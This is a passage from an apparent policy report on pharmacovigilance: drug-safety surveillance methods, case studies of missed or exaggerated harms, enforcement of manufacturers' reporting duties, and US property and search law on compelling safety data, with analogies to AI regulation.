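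The pilot contract was worth $120 million over five years, and its successor up to $150 million. That is at most $30 million a year, or about 17 cents for each of the 178 million people then covered, and less than the FDA was spending on its databases of reports. One FDA manager put the running costs alone at around $10 million a year. The current user-fee agreement, which includes commitments to maintain Sentinel, ends in September 2027, and the FDA is considering how to modernise the system as part of the renewal.

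Sentinel most often provides reassurance. The Sentinel Operations Center counts 86 studies between 2022 and 2024, which contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal, while 17 led the FDA to conclude that no action was needed. Reassurance can also change policy. The FDA had required regular blood tests for patients on the schizophrenia drug clozapine, which can destroy white blood cells, and pharmacies and doctors had to document the tests. Sentinel's data on use, testing and harm contributed to the FDA's decision to end that programme in June 2025.

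Some critics worry that such reassurance may be false. If claims data miss half the cases of a harm, its rate looks half as high, and a real difference between two drugs is harder to detect. The reliability of a finding of no increased risk therefore depends on how well the codes identify cases, which is a reason for the FDA to be strict about sufficiency.

Outsiders can check some of this work. The FDA posted 221 analyses from 93 studies between 2022 and 2024, along with 39 packages of code. Drug manufacturers have used Sentinel's tools, and a Canadian research network has adopted them, which lets regulators run the same query in both countries. But the agency has withheld details of 31 of the 579 safety concerns, and there is no central public database of the rest. Insurers also control their own records, so a researcher who doubts a reassuring result can read the program and run it on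 other data, but needs the insurers' cooperation to repeat the original analysis.

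## Spontaneous and active surveillance on the same safety questions

On some safety questions, regulators and researchers have had both spontaneous reports and health records. In the three cases below, each method was misleading at least once, in different ways.

### Rotavirus vaccines and bowel obstruction

In August 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. A few babies in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The label mentioned these cases, but nobody knew whether the vaccine had caused them.

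By early July 1999, the American vaccine database, VAERS, had received 15 reports of intussusception after about 1.5 million doses of the vaccine. At the normal rate in infants, about 15 cases would occur by chance in the week after that many doses, so the count alone did not show that the vaccine was causing cases. But most of the babies had fallen ill within a week of a dose, usually their first, and doctors had probably not reported every case. The CDC advised doctors that month to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

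Researchers then ran planned studies to measure the risk. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* cites their estimate of about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with the risk more than 30 times normal three to seven days after the first dose. Researchers could not have calculated either figure from the fifteen reports, but those reports had revealed the problem in less than a year.

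The FDA approved two successors, RotaTeq in 2006 and Rotarix in 2008, after much larger trials. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants*, pooled 25 vaccine trials with about 200,000 participants and found no increase in intussusception. By September 2007, VAERS had received 160 reports of intussusception after RotaTeq. According to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the reporting rate over the three weeks after vaccination was no higher than the illness's normal rate, but the cases again clustered in the first week. Vaccine Safety Datalink data showed no increase among infants vaccinated up to February 2010.

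The Datalink's result was too imprecise to rule out the higher risk found in other countries. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* gives the American risk in the week after the first dose as 1.2 times normal, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 6.8. Observing a single case when about 0.8 are expected gives an interval like that. Researchers in Mexico and Australia put the risk in that week at roughly four to six times normal, which is within the American interval.

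Larger American studies later found the risk too. One 2014 study in the vaccine arm of Mini-Sentinel estimated that RotaTeq caused about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses, roughly a seventh of RotaShield's risk. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccines.

Richard Platt warned about small populations in *Using health plan data to improve post-marketing safety* (2007). Doctors had reported 15 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after 5.7 million doses of the meningitis vaccine Menactra. The Datalink checked 98,514 doses and found no cases. But those doses provided only 11,000 person-years of follow-up, in which the normal rate would produce 0.1 to 0.2 cases. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been more than 13 times normal.

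### Dabigatran and bleeding

In October 2010 the FDA approved dabigatran (Pradaxa), an alternative to the older blood thinner warfarin, to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. All such drugs cause bleeding, but the number of bleeding reports surprised the agency. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) describes a higher rate of reported bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin over the same period, although the main trial had found no significant difference between the drugs. The FDA issued a public warning in December 2011. Its reviewers also looked for signs that doctors were misusing the drug and found none.

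The agency then ran one of Mini-Sentinel's standard programs on insurance records up to the end of 2011. It found 1.6 cases of stomach or bowel bleeding per 100,000 days on dabigatran and 3.5 on warfarin, or about 6 and 13 per 1,000 patient-years. Southworth and colleagues concluded that the reports were an example of "stimulated reporting", in which doctors are more alert to harms from a new drug. Suppose each drug causes 1,000 bleeds, and doctors report one in ten for dabigatran but one in a hundred for warfarin, which they have known for decades. The FDA would then receive 100 reports about dabigatran and 10 about warfarin.

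MM+M reported in 2013 that the officials acknowledged the query had not adjusted for differences between the patients or checked their medical records. These omissions probably affected the query's result. The NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel* contrasts the query with pooled randomised trials, in which dabigatran raised the risk of this kind of bleeding by 41%.

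The results of the FDA's next study agreed with those of the trials. *Cardiovascular, Bleeding, and Mortality Risks in Elderly Medicare Patients Treated With Dabigatran* (Graham, Reichman and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 134,000 older patients and adjusted for recorded differences between them. Stomach and bowel bleeding was 28% more common on dabigatran, but bleeding inside the skull, which is far more dangerous, was about two-thirds less common. Strokes and deaths were also less common. The FDA suggested that the two studies' results differed because the Medicare patients were older, according to the Pink Sheet's *Pradaxa Increases GI Bleeding But Not Heart Attack Risk, Medicare Data Show*. Uncorrected confounding in the first study could also explain the difference.

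The reports therefore exaggerated the danger, and the quick query missed a real increase in one kind of bleeding. The FDA's decision to keep the drug on the market still looks right, though good evidence for it didn't arrive until 2014. But Hernandez and colleagues found more bleeding on dabigatran and attributed the FDA's earlier result to its failure to adjust, as MDedge's *FDA-released safety data on dabigatran vs. warfarin reassuring* reports.

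### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Several teams have reanalysed old health records to see when they would have revealed rofecoxib's effect on the heart. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (Brown et al., 2007) applied the maximised sequential probability ratio test to the records of nine American health plans. It covered five known harms, including heart attacks from rofecoxib, and two control pairs in which the drug was not thought to cause the harm. The test raised an alarm for four of the five harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and for neither control. Two controls are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because even a test that gave false alarms 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing both.

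Platt presented a comparison of rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in the same network of health plans, with 7 million members. The alarm came in month 34, after 28 heart attacks among new users when about 16 were expected. (The formula for the test statistic gives about 3.9.) Counted from the drug's American launch, month 34 fell in early 2002, about two and a half years before Merck withdrew the drug.

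Platt estimated that monitoring 100 million people would have raised the alarm in the second or third month. That seems too optimistic, because insurance claims arrive late, a new drug usually has few users at first, and the harm may take time to appear. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) found a clear increase in cardiovascular events only among patients who had taken rofecoxib continuously for more than three months.

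Their study used the successor to Britain's General Practice Research Database and counted strokes and heart failure as well as heart attacks. They also summarise a Danish reconstruction. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) used seven databases in four European countries.

| Records | Comparison | First alarm |
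|---|---|---|
| US health plans | New users of rofecoxib and of naproxen | Month 34 |
| Seven European databases | Heart attack rates on and off rofecoxib | Third quarter of 2000, within six months of the first use there |
| British GP records | Each patient's use just before the event and earlier | After 2 years |
| British GP records | Patients who had an event and similar patients who did not | After 3 years |
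| Danish registers | Each patient's use over time, corrected for prescribing trends | After 1.5 years |
| Danish registers | Groups of patients followed over time | After 3.5 years |

The fastest results need the most caution. The European estimate began at 4.5 times the normal risk and later settled at around 2, but the method did not correct for confounding, so the earliest users may have been less healthy. Comparing patients with their own past removes differences that stay constant, such as sex. But if more people are starting a drug each month, patients are more likely to be taking it just before a heart attack than a year earlier, even if the drug is harmless. In the British data, comparing patients with their own past gave a risk of 3.9 times normal after two years and 1.8 over the whole period. The Danish team corrected for the trend and still got an alarm at 18 months, which is perhaps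 the best evidence that the risk could have been detected quickly from records.

Patadia and colleagues also searched VigiBase, where the alarm came only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. Of the 2,422 heart attacks reported there, 93% had happened before the withdrawal but reached the database afterwards. This suggests that doctors, patients or their lawyers connected the heart attacks with the drug only once the drug was in the news. However, the three search terms listed do not include plain "myocardial infarction", so the search may have missed earlier reports.

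Spontaneous reports did better in Australia and France. According to *Comparing time to adverse drug reaction signals in a spontaneous reporting database*, Australian reports and Australian insurance claims both produced a signal within one to three years of rofecoxib's arrival on the market. In France, reports of blood clots were unusually common for rofecoxib by the end of 2001.

An earlier warning might not have changed much. By mid-2000, Merck's own trial had shown more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking naproxen, and many people attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. A warning from the American health plans could have been explained the same way, because they also compared rofecoxib with naproxen.

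### Error rates on known harms

Three cases can't show how often either method is wrong. To measure that, researchers run a method on many drug-harm pairs for which they already know whether the drug causes the harm. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), the research group that developed the data format DARWIN EU uses, did this in ten American databases, using nine pairs with an established link and 44 with no known link, called negative controls.

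*Establishing Operating Characteristics of Active Surveillance Approaches* (Ryan, 2011) reports results for one leading method, which balances the groups on many items in the patients' records. The method detected five of the nine harms and raised false alarms for eight of the 44 controls. The harms it missed included bleeding caused by warfarin, which is among the best-known side effects in medicine.

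The other methods did no better overall. When Ryan set each method to catch half the real harms, the false alarm rate was between 16% and 30%. At the usual 5% significance level, every method gave false alarms for more than 15% of the negative controls. Bias explains much of the gap between 5% and 15%, since a significance test allows only for chance. Madigan, Stang and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies*, call the usual confidence intervals and p-values "substantially invalid" in such data. They propose running each analysis on negative controls first, measuring how far the results are from zero effect, and adjusting the threshold to match.

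Later work was more encouraging. *A Comparison of the Empirical Performance of Methods for a Risk Identification System* (Ryan, Stang and colleagues, 2013) found that methods comparing patients with themselves were consistently more accurate than those comparing different patients, at least for the four harms tested.

*Evaluating performance of electronic healthcare records and spontaneous reporting data in drug safety signal detection* (2015) tests both kinds of data on ten types of harm. On its figures, spontaneous reporting performed better and is the cheaper method. Reports to the FDA identified 77% of the known harms and correctly cleared 98% of the controls. European health records identified between 45% and 73% of the harms, depending on the analysis, and cleared 82% to 96% of the controls.

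### The problem of hindsight

All these tests use harms that had already been discovered, which makes detection look easier than it was. For spontaneous reports, the distortion comes mainly from timing. Many reports arrive after a warning, as they did for rofecoxib, and a test that counts them credits the method with detecting a harm that was already public. Many of the known harms were also first discovered through such reports. Warnings can have the opposite effect on health records, making the method look worse, because doctors who have read a warning may stop giving the drug to patients at risk. When the 2015 comparison used only data from before the first regulatory action, the health records method detected substantially more of the harms.

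Hindsight also gives the records an advantage, because the analysts know which harm to look for. A team monitoring rofecoxib from its launch might have watched for 50 possible harms, and at OMOP's error rates it would have faced eight or more false alarms. It would also have had to choose a comparison drug and a length of follow-up without knowing which choices would work. The range of dates in the rofecoxib table shows how much these choices matter.

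The objection is weaker for rofecoxib than for most drugs, because the trial had given everyone a reason to watch for heart attacks from 2000. The Vaccine Safety Datalink also provides some real-time evidence. In 2008 it detected the extra seizures from the combined measles and chickenpox vaccine while doctors were still giving the vaccine. But the benchmarks are narrow. The systematic review *Methods for drug safety signal detection using routinely collected observational electronic health care data* found 25 studies of accuracy, 15 of which took their data from just three projects.

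### Matching the method to the task

OMOP's error rates help explain why health records are better for checking a suspicion than for finding an unexpected harm. The table takes the results for the method that caught five of nine harms and applies them to three starting points.

| Chance beforehand that the drug causes the harm | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
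| 17%, as in OMOP's test | 38% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 35% |

If analysts search so widely that perhaps one pair in a hundred is real, 97% of the alarms are false. Spontaneous reports also produce many false alarms, but each report describes what happened to a patient, and someone has already judged that the drug might be responsible. Spontaneous reports are therefore the better tool for finding unexpected harms like RotaShield's. Easier reporting would help. The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet?* describes a Boston trial of software that let doctors report directly from a patient's electronic chart. The 26 clinicians involved sent 217 reports in five months, after sending none in the previous year.

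Measuring a rate requires records, which are also better than spontaneous reports when the feared harm is a common illness like a heart attack. The dabigatran case suggests treating a quick, unadjusted rate as provisional, especially when it contradicts randomised trials.

A finding of "no increased risk" may not rule out a feared harm. In the table, a regulator who starts with a 50% suspicion and gets no alarm should still think there is a 35% chance that the harm is real. A larger or better-adjusted study can do much more to rule out a harm, but how much depends on the upper end of its confidence interval. The Datalink's upper limit for RotaTeq was 6.8 times the normal risk, which excluded a thirtyfold increase like RotaShield's but not the smaller increase that researchers found in Mexico and Australia.

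## Checking that companies report what they know

Spontaneous reports are good at revealing unexpected harms, but most of them pass through the manufacturer before a regulator sees them. In 2013, patients and doctors sent only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports directly to the FDA (Andrews 2015, *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*). The law can require a company to pass on evidence against its own product, but the company can safely ignore that requirement unless someone can discover the breach and the penalty is large enough to deter it.

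### Tracing one complaint

Suppose the woman who developed liver failure on her new arthritis drug belongs to the manufacturer's patient support programme, which deals with insurance claims and deliveries. A contractor runs the programme, and one of its call handlers phones her every month. On 1 June she mentions that she has been in hospital with liver failure.

The call handler should write this down and send it to the company's drug safety staff. The 15-day reporting period has already started, because in the US it runs from the day the contractor has the minimum information for a valid report. If the contractor takes ten days to pass the case on, the safety staff have five left. Because the company arranged the call, the safety staff must first judge whether the drug might have caused the harm. If they decide it might have, they send the FDA a report and keep the electronic receipt.

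An inspector can follow the same route years later. Under the FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Drug Experience (PADE) Inspections Compliance Program* (2022), the manual for these visits, inspectors check how a company monitors its patient programmes, complaint files, lawsuits, social media pages and requests for medical information. They might take a sample of call notes, pick out those that mention a harm, and look for each one in the company's safety database and then among the reports it sent to the FDA. Comparing a note with its report shows whether the company gave the true date of receipt and whether it replaced a term such as "liver failure" with a milder one. If the company omitted or misrepresented relevant information, the inspector copies both documents.

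Inspectors who start with the submitted reports can find wrong dates and missing details, but not cases that nobody entered. To find those, they have to start with the call notes. This is why the ten-year retention rule covers records of cases the company never sent to the FDA. If the contractor could delete its notes after a month, an inspector would have nothing to compare with the reports.

EU law also requires each company to appoint a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who must live and work in the EU. Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module III* (2014), inspectors should check that this person can see the company's performance figures and audit reports and can act on problems. The company must also keep a pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes how it collects and processes safety data, and give it to regulators on request.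 Inspectors use the file to plan their visits and check that it is complete. They can therefore find some problems before reviewing any calls, such as a file that doesn't mention the contractor's call centre.

US and European regulators choose which companies to inspect based on risk, and they announce most inspections in advance. The notice gives a company time to tidy its procedures, but inventing years of consistent call notes would be much harder.

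### Penalties on paper

European authorities can order a recall, suspend a drug's authorisation, impose fines or refer a case for prosecution. They can also delay approval of a company's next drug until the company has fixed the problem. This restores some of the bargaining power that regulators lose once a drug is on sale.

When a company breaks the reporting rules, the FDA usually begins with a letter. If the company keeps breaking them, the agency can seek an injunction, and its inspectors should refer evidence of false or withheld information to criminal investigators. But it cannot seize a drug for reporting failures unless it has first withdrawn the drug's approval. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of the consumer group Public Citizen, has urged the FDA to withdraw approvals from a few of the worst offenders as a warning to others. The agency is understandably reluctant to take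 a drug away from patients who depend on it.

### How many reports arrive late

*Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined more than 1.6 million urgent reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014, and measured how long each took to arrive. Psychiatric News gives the breakdown in *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported*.

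| Time taken to reach the FDA | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 days | 90.1% |
| 16 to 90 days | 5.2% |
| 91 to 180 days | 2.2% |
| More than 180 days | 2.5% |

About 160,000 reports were late, including about 40,500 involving deaths, according to BioPharma Dive. Almost 6% of the reports involving a death took more than 90 days, compared with 4% of the rest. The researchers saw no plausible practical reason for such long delays. Some of the difference may be innocent, since a patient's death can make a minor case urgent weeks after the company first heard of it. A Tufts University researcher quoted by BioPharma Dive objects that speed should not come before accuracy, but a company can send what it knows within 15 days and correct it later.

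The true rate of non-compliance is probably higher, because the study relied on dates supplied by the companies and could not include reports they never sent. Andrews notes that the FDA has sent letters accusing companies of misstating when they received a report, and of classifying serious harms as non-serious to avoid the deadline.

The law imposed a clear duty here, and the FDA could have detected these delays without visiting any company, because the dates were in reports it already had. But it lacked a routine penalty for lateness.

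FDA inspectors still found this problem when they visited Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic, in January and February 2025. Some reports were more than 800 days late, and the company's written procedures hindered reporting, according to BioSpace. The cases included two deaths and a suicide, though the FDA did not say whether Ozempic had caused them (Bloomberg Law's *Novo Warned on Lax Reporting of Ozempic Side Effects, Deaths* (2026)). The warning letter from the FDA (2026) is dated 5 March 2026, 13 months after the inspection ended. Novo Nordisk (2026) responded that it had taken steps to address the findings and would take more.

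### Roche's unread reports

In 2012 Britain's MHRA inspected the Swiss company Roche as part of a routine European programme. During the inspection, Roche identified about 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme that nobody had assessed as possible drug reactions. They included 15,161 deaths, according to a press release from the European Medicines Agency (2012). The support programme handled insurance payments and shipments of medicine, so it recorded all deaths among its patients, from any cause. Many may have died of the disease the drug was meant to treat. Roche later gave a smaller total for the reports, which regulators had not yet verified. The inspectors also found failings in how the company had evaluated and reported about 23,000 other suspected reactions and about 600 cases from clinical trials.

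European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine* reports that outside contractors provided the programme for Genentech, Roche's American subsidiary. Fox News quoted Roche's statement that the failure was not intentional. This is plausible, because people hired to process insurance claims may not realise that a remark about a hospital stay is a safety report. Roche was already required to have a qualified person, but that person could act only on cases that reached the safety department.

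EMA opened an infringement procedure against Roche in October 2012, covering 19 drugs. It was the first under the EU's Penalties Regulation, which allows fines of up to 5% of a company's EU turnover, according to the law firm commentary *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (Van Bael & Bellis, 2017). The case took five years, partly because the European Commission sent the file back to EMA for further inquiry. The Commission closed it without a fine in December 2017, satisfied with Roche's improvements. By then EMA had reviewed the additional data and found no important new safety concerns (EMA, *Infringement procedure against Roche*).

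Roche had a duty to report, and a routine inspection exposed the breach, but the Commission imposed no penalty. The law firm welcomed this leniency as pragmatic. The French drug bulletin Prescrire criticised it and pointed out that the Commission can impose a fine only if, among other conditions, the breach had substantial consequences for public health. That condition makes punishment depend partly on luck, because a company that leaves 80,000 reports unread cannot know that they are harmless. Roche did still have to review the whole backlog in public view and rebuild its reporting system.

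### GlaxoSmithKline's missing studies

Between 2001 and 2007, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) left some safety data on its diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) out of its reports to the FDA. The missing data included two studies that GSK carried out because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*.

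The FDA inspected GSK in 2007 and sent it a warning letter in March 2008. The letter listed nine studies that GSK had not disclosed until September 2007 and 11 others missing from its annual reports, according to Environmental News Network's *U.S. FDA says Glaxo failed to report Avandia data*. GSK called the omissions inadvertent and, in a statement carried by BioSpace, *GlaxoSmithKline Confirms Receipt of FDA Warning Letter on Regulatory Reporting*, stressed that much of the information had reached the agency by other routes.

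A missing study is harder to spot than a late case report, because an annual report that omits a study can look complete unless the reader has a separate list of the company's studies. FDA inspectors now select several annual reports and check that they give the status of post-marketing studies. The reports can also be compared with public trial registries.

In 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge of failing to report the data and to pay a $242.6 million fine. This was part of a $3 billion settlement that mostly concerned other matters, such as the illegal promotion of antidepressants. The fine equaled roughly one month of Avandia's sales at their peak of about $3 billion a year, and it came five years after the inspection. The law required companies to report and set a substantial penalty, but detecting the failures took up to six years. A company that expected such a delay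 might have considered the risk worth taking. GSK also signed a five-year agreement that let it take back executives' bonuses after serious misconduct, which may deter managers more than a fine that shareholders pay.

*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* reports that three other manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four other drugs, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. The study also describes a 1993 company report on tissue scarring in mice given gadodiamide, a dye used in medical scans. Lawyers discovered the report only in 2010.

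### The FDA's hidden device reports

Regulators can also keep safety data from the people who need them. Manufacturers of medical devices must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and doctors and engineers search a public database of those reports. From 1997 the FDA let some manufacturers report certain well-known problems in periodic summaries that did not appear in the database. Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency had granted 108 of these exemptions.

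KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* reported in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, had never heard of the programme.

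Under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, a pelvic mesh manufacturer could attach a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 cases to a single public "injury" report, so anyone counting reports would have counted them as one.

The FDA ended the summary programme in June 2019 and released 5.7 million of the hidden reports. Nearly half a million of them concerned breast implants, according to Medical Xpress (2019). The FDA had received the stapler reports for years, but it began reviewing stapler safety only after KFF Health News published its investigation. It later placed the devices under stricter control. The companies with exemptions had largely done what the FDA asked, but no rule required the FDA to publish a current list of exempted devices, so doctors could not tell that the public figures were incomplete.

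### Penalties and over-reporting

The device programme also supports an objection to heavy penalties. If a company risks prosecution for missing an important report but loses nothing by sending a worthless one, it will send everything, and reviewers may overlook the useful cases. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped create the programme, told KFF Health News that it followed under-reporting scandals that had led to criminal penalties for device companies. About 15 reviewers then received thousands of reports every month, many so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing".

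Too many reports can also hide a signal statistically. If the arthritis drug's nervous manufacturer doubles its 1,000 reports by adding trivial or unrelated events, liver failure falls from 3% of reports to 1.5%, and the proportional reporting ratio drops from 5.0 to 2.5. Roche's backlog also supports the objection, because the additional data revealed no important new safety concern.

But a regulator can reduce the volume of reports without hiding anything. The FDA's replacement programme lets device manufacturers summarise some malfunctions every quarter, but the summaries are public, and companies must still report deaths and serious injuries individually. A regulator can also penalise companies for giving false dates or having no procedure for reading call notes, instead of for every missed case. Companies would then have less reason to send reports purely to protect themselves.

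The objection is much weaker for withheld studies. GSK's 20 missing or omitted studies would not have overwhelmed the FDA's reviewers, and a law could punish such omissions severely with little risk that excess reporting would obscure useful evidence.

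## When safety data count as company property

Several companies required to hand over damaging studies have challenged the law in court, arguing that the data are their property. American courts have decided such cases mainly under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Fourth, which bars unreasonable searches. European courts have interpreted a law on public access to documents.

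### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Pesticide makers, like drug makers, need a regulator's permission to sell. To get it, the chemical company Monsanto gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental studies that had cost more than $23.6 million. In 1978 Congress let the EPA use such studies when it judged a rival's application, and disclose them to the public. Monsanto sued, and the US Supreme Court decided the case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, in 1984.

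The justices first held that the studies could be property. State law defines property, and Monsanto had its headquarters in Missouri, which protected as a trade secret any compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it. The EPA argued that Congress could override state property law, but the Court replied that the Fifth Amendment would then protect nothing.

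But the government does not "take" property every time it lowers the property's value. Courts consider the economic effect, the character of the government's action, and what the owner could reasonably count on when it invested (its "reasonable investment-backed expectations"). In this case the justices thought the last factor was enough to decide the matter, and those expectations depended on when Monsanto had submitted each study.

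| Date of submission | Terms at that time | Later use or disclosure by the EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule on the confidentiality of safety studies | Not a taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA had to keep designated trade secrets confidential | A taking, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The public could see most safety data, and rivals could rely on them after a set period | Not a taking |

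Suppose Monsanto had submitted similar studies of rats in 1971, 1975 and 1979, and the EPA published all three in 1985. In 1971 Congress had banned the disclosure of pesticide formulas but had said nothing about safety studies. A criminal statute punished officials who leaked trade secrets without authority, but Congress could authorise disclosure whenever it liked. The Court thought a company in an industry that worried the public should have seen this coming. (Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about this period.)

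By 1975, companies could mark trade secrets in the data they gave the EPA, and Congress had forbidden the agency to disclose those secrets or use them to assess a rival's application without consent. The EPA thought this protection covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes, but lower courts applied it to safety studies too. Publishing a study submitted in 1975 would therefore break an explicit promise. When Monsanto submitted a study in 1979, it knew the EPA could publish it, but went ahead because it wanted permission to sell its product.

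Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was compensation rather than secrecy. A rival that relied on Monsanto's studies had to offer payment, arbitrators could set the amount, and Monsanto could claim any shortfall from the government. The Court therefore lifted the lower court's order blocking the 1978 law.

*Monsanto* is good legal support for setting terms before companies hand over data, but it doesn't show that a late rule must fail. Congress also changed the rules after companies had submitted the pre-1972 studies, and the government owed nothing for them. The government lost its freedom to change the terms without paying because it had promised secrecy. Legislators who write confidentiality clauses into AI laws may be making similar promises, and a later legislature might have to pay to change the terms.

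### Data in exchange for a licence

The Court treated submissions like those of 1979 as a voluntary exchange in which Monsanto gave up control of its data and got a licence. Two later cases limit that reasoning.

In 1996 Massachusetts ordered tobacco companies to list the ingredients of every brand in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies, which had spent millions of dollars developing their formulas, sued before handing anything over. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled for them by two votes to one in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002).

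Judge Juan Torruella reasoned that Monsanto had received something valuable from the government, namely a registration and a period of exclusive use for data on new ingredients. He did not consider permission to keep selling a lawful product to be such a benefit. He also denied that a disclosure law becomes valid because it has been in force for years. If he is right, legislating early gives less protection than *Monsanto* suggests. However, the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) points out that the three judges split three ways, so the case is a weak precedent. Judge Bruce Selya, who also sided with the companies, thought their expectation of secrecy was enough to decide the case.

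The companies objected to publication. They already gave Texas the ingredients of each brand, which the state kept confidential, and they told Minnesota which brands contained certain targeted substances. Torruella thought rules like these might achieve what Massachusetts wanted. A regulator's right to read secret data is therefore easier to defend than a right to publish them.

The second case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), was about raisins. To keep prices stable, the U.S. Department of Agriculture had required growers to give it part of their crop for free, 47% in one year. It defended this as a condition of selling the rest and cited *Monsanto*. Eight of the nine justices found a taking, holding that selling produce is not a special benefit comparable to a permit for hazardous chemicals. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "Raisins are not dangerous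 pesticides; they are a healthy snack," in a passage quoted in Government Executive's *Supreme Court To USDA* (2015).

*Monsanto* still applies to dangerous products after *Horne*. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court added that governments can generally make reasonable health and safety inspections a condition of a licence. The FDA's access to drug makers' records, a condition of drug approval since 1962, looks secure on this reasoning.

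No general US law, however, requires AI developers to get a licence before releasing a model, so a state that forced them to publish trade secrets would face the argument that won in Massachusetts. The state could reply that a frontier model is a dangerous product like a pesticide, not an ordinary one like raisins, but it would still have to show what the developer received in exchange for the disclosure.

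### Records the company still holds

Monsanto sent its studies to the EPA, but AI developers keep most of their telemetry on their own servers. An overseer that wants this data may have to compel a developer to produce it, which raises the question of whether the demand is an unreasonable search.

The closest case is the U.S. District Court's *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y* (2019). In 2018 New York City passed a law requiring rental platforms to report every month on every short-term rental in the city, including the host's name, address, telephone number and earnings, so that officials could find illegal rentals. Airbnb and a competitor, HomeAway, sued, and a judge suspended the law before it took effect.

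Judge Paul Engelmayer held that the demand counted as a search even though no official would enter a building. Following a 2015 Supreme Court case about hotel guest registers, he rejected the city's argument that the platforms had no privacy of their own to protect because the records were about users. A business has its own reasons to keep customer records private. If the records were disclosed, rivals could exploit them and customers might leave. A company can therefore resist a demand for data that its users supplied.

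The law probably failed for two reasons. First, it gave platforms no chance to take objections to a neutral decision-maker before each deadline, even though a missing record could cost them $1,500 or more. On the city's first reading of the law, Airbnb could have faced more than $1 billion in penalties for 2016. Second, the demand was enormous and would have covered over 700,000 Airbnb bookings that year, whether or not anyone suspected the hosts of anything. The city had previously sent the two platforms 15 targeted subpoenas (formal demands for specific records) and hadn't shown that these were inadequate. Engelmayer worried that the same logic would let the city collect every patient's medical records each month to look for billing fraud.

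Engelmayer found the platforms' other arguments weaker. He doubted that the law violated their freedom of speech, the argument that had won *Sorrell* for data firms. He was also not persuaded by their claim under the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what online services may tell the government about their customers. The platforms had already warned users in their terms of service that officials might see their data.

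This was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the city was looking for lawbreakers. Courts sometimes allow broader searches for other purposes, or in a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as mining and firearms. Airbnb and the city settled in 2020, and the city changed the law to require quarterly reports on fewer listings.

An AI regulator that demanded every conversation log each month would probably face stronger versions of the same objections, because conversations reveal more than bookings do. Its demand would be easier to defend if it asked for usage totals, or for records relevant to a particular suspected harm, and let the developer contest the request before paying a penalty. A distributed query, as used in Sentinel, should also help because the logs would stay with the developer.

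### What counts as a trade secret

Missouri's definition of a trade secret covered almost any valuable information that a company kept from its rivals. A year before *Monsanto*, another court had adopted a much narrower definition for the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see federal records. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure.

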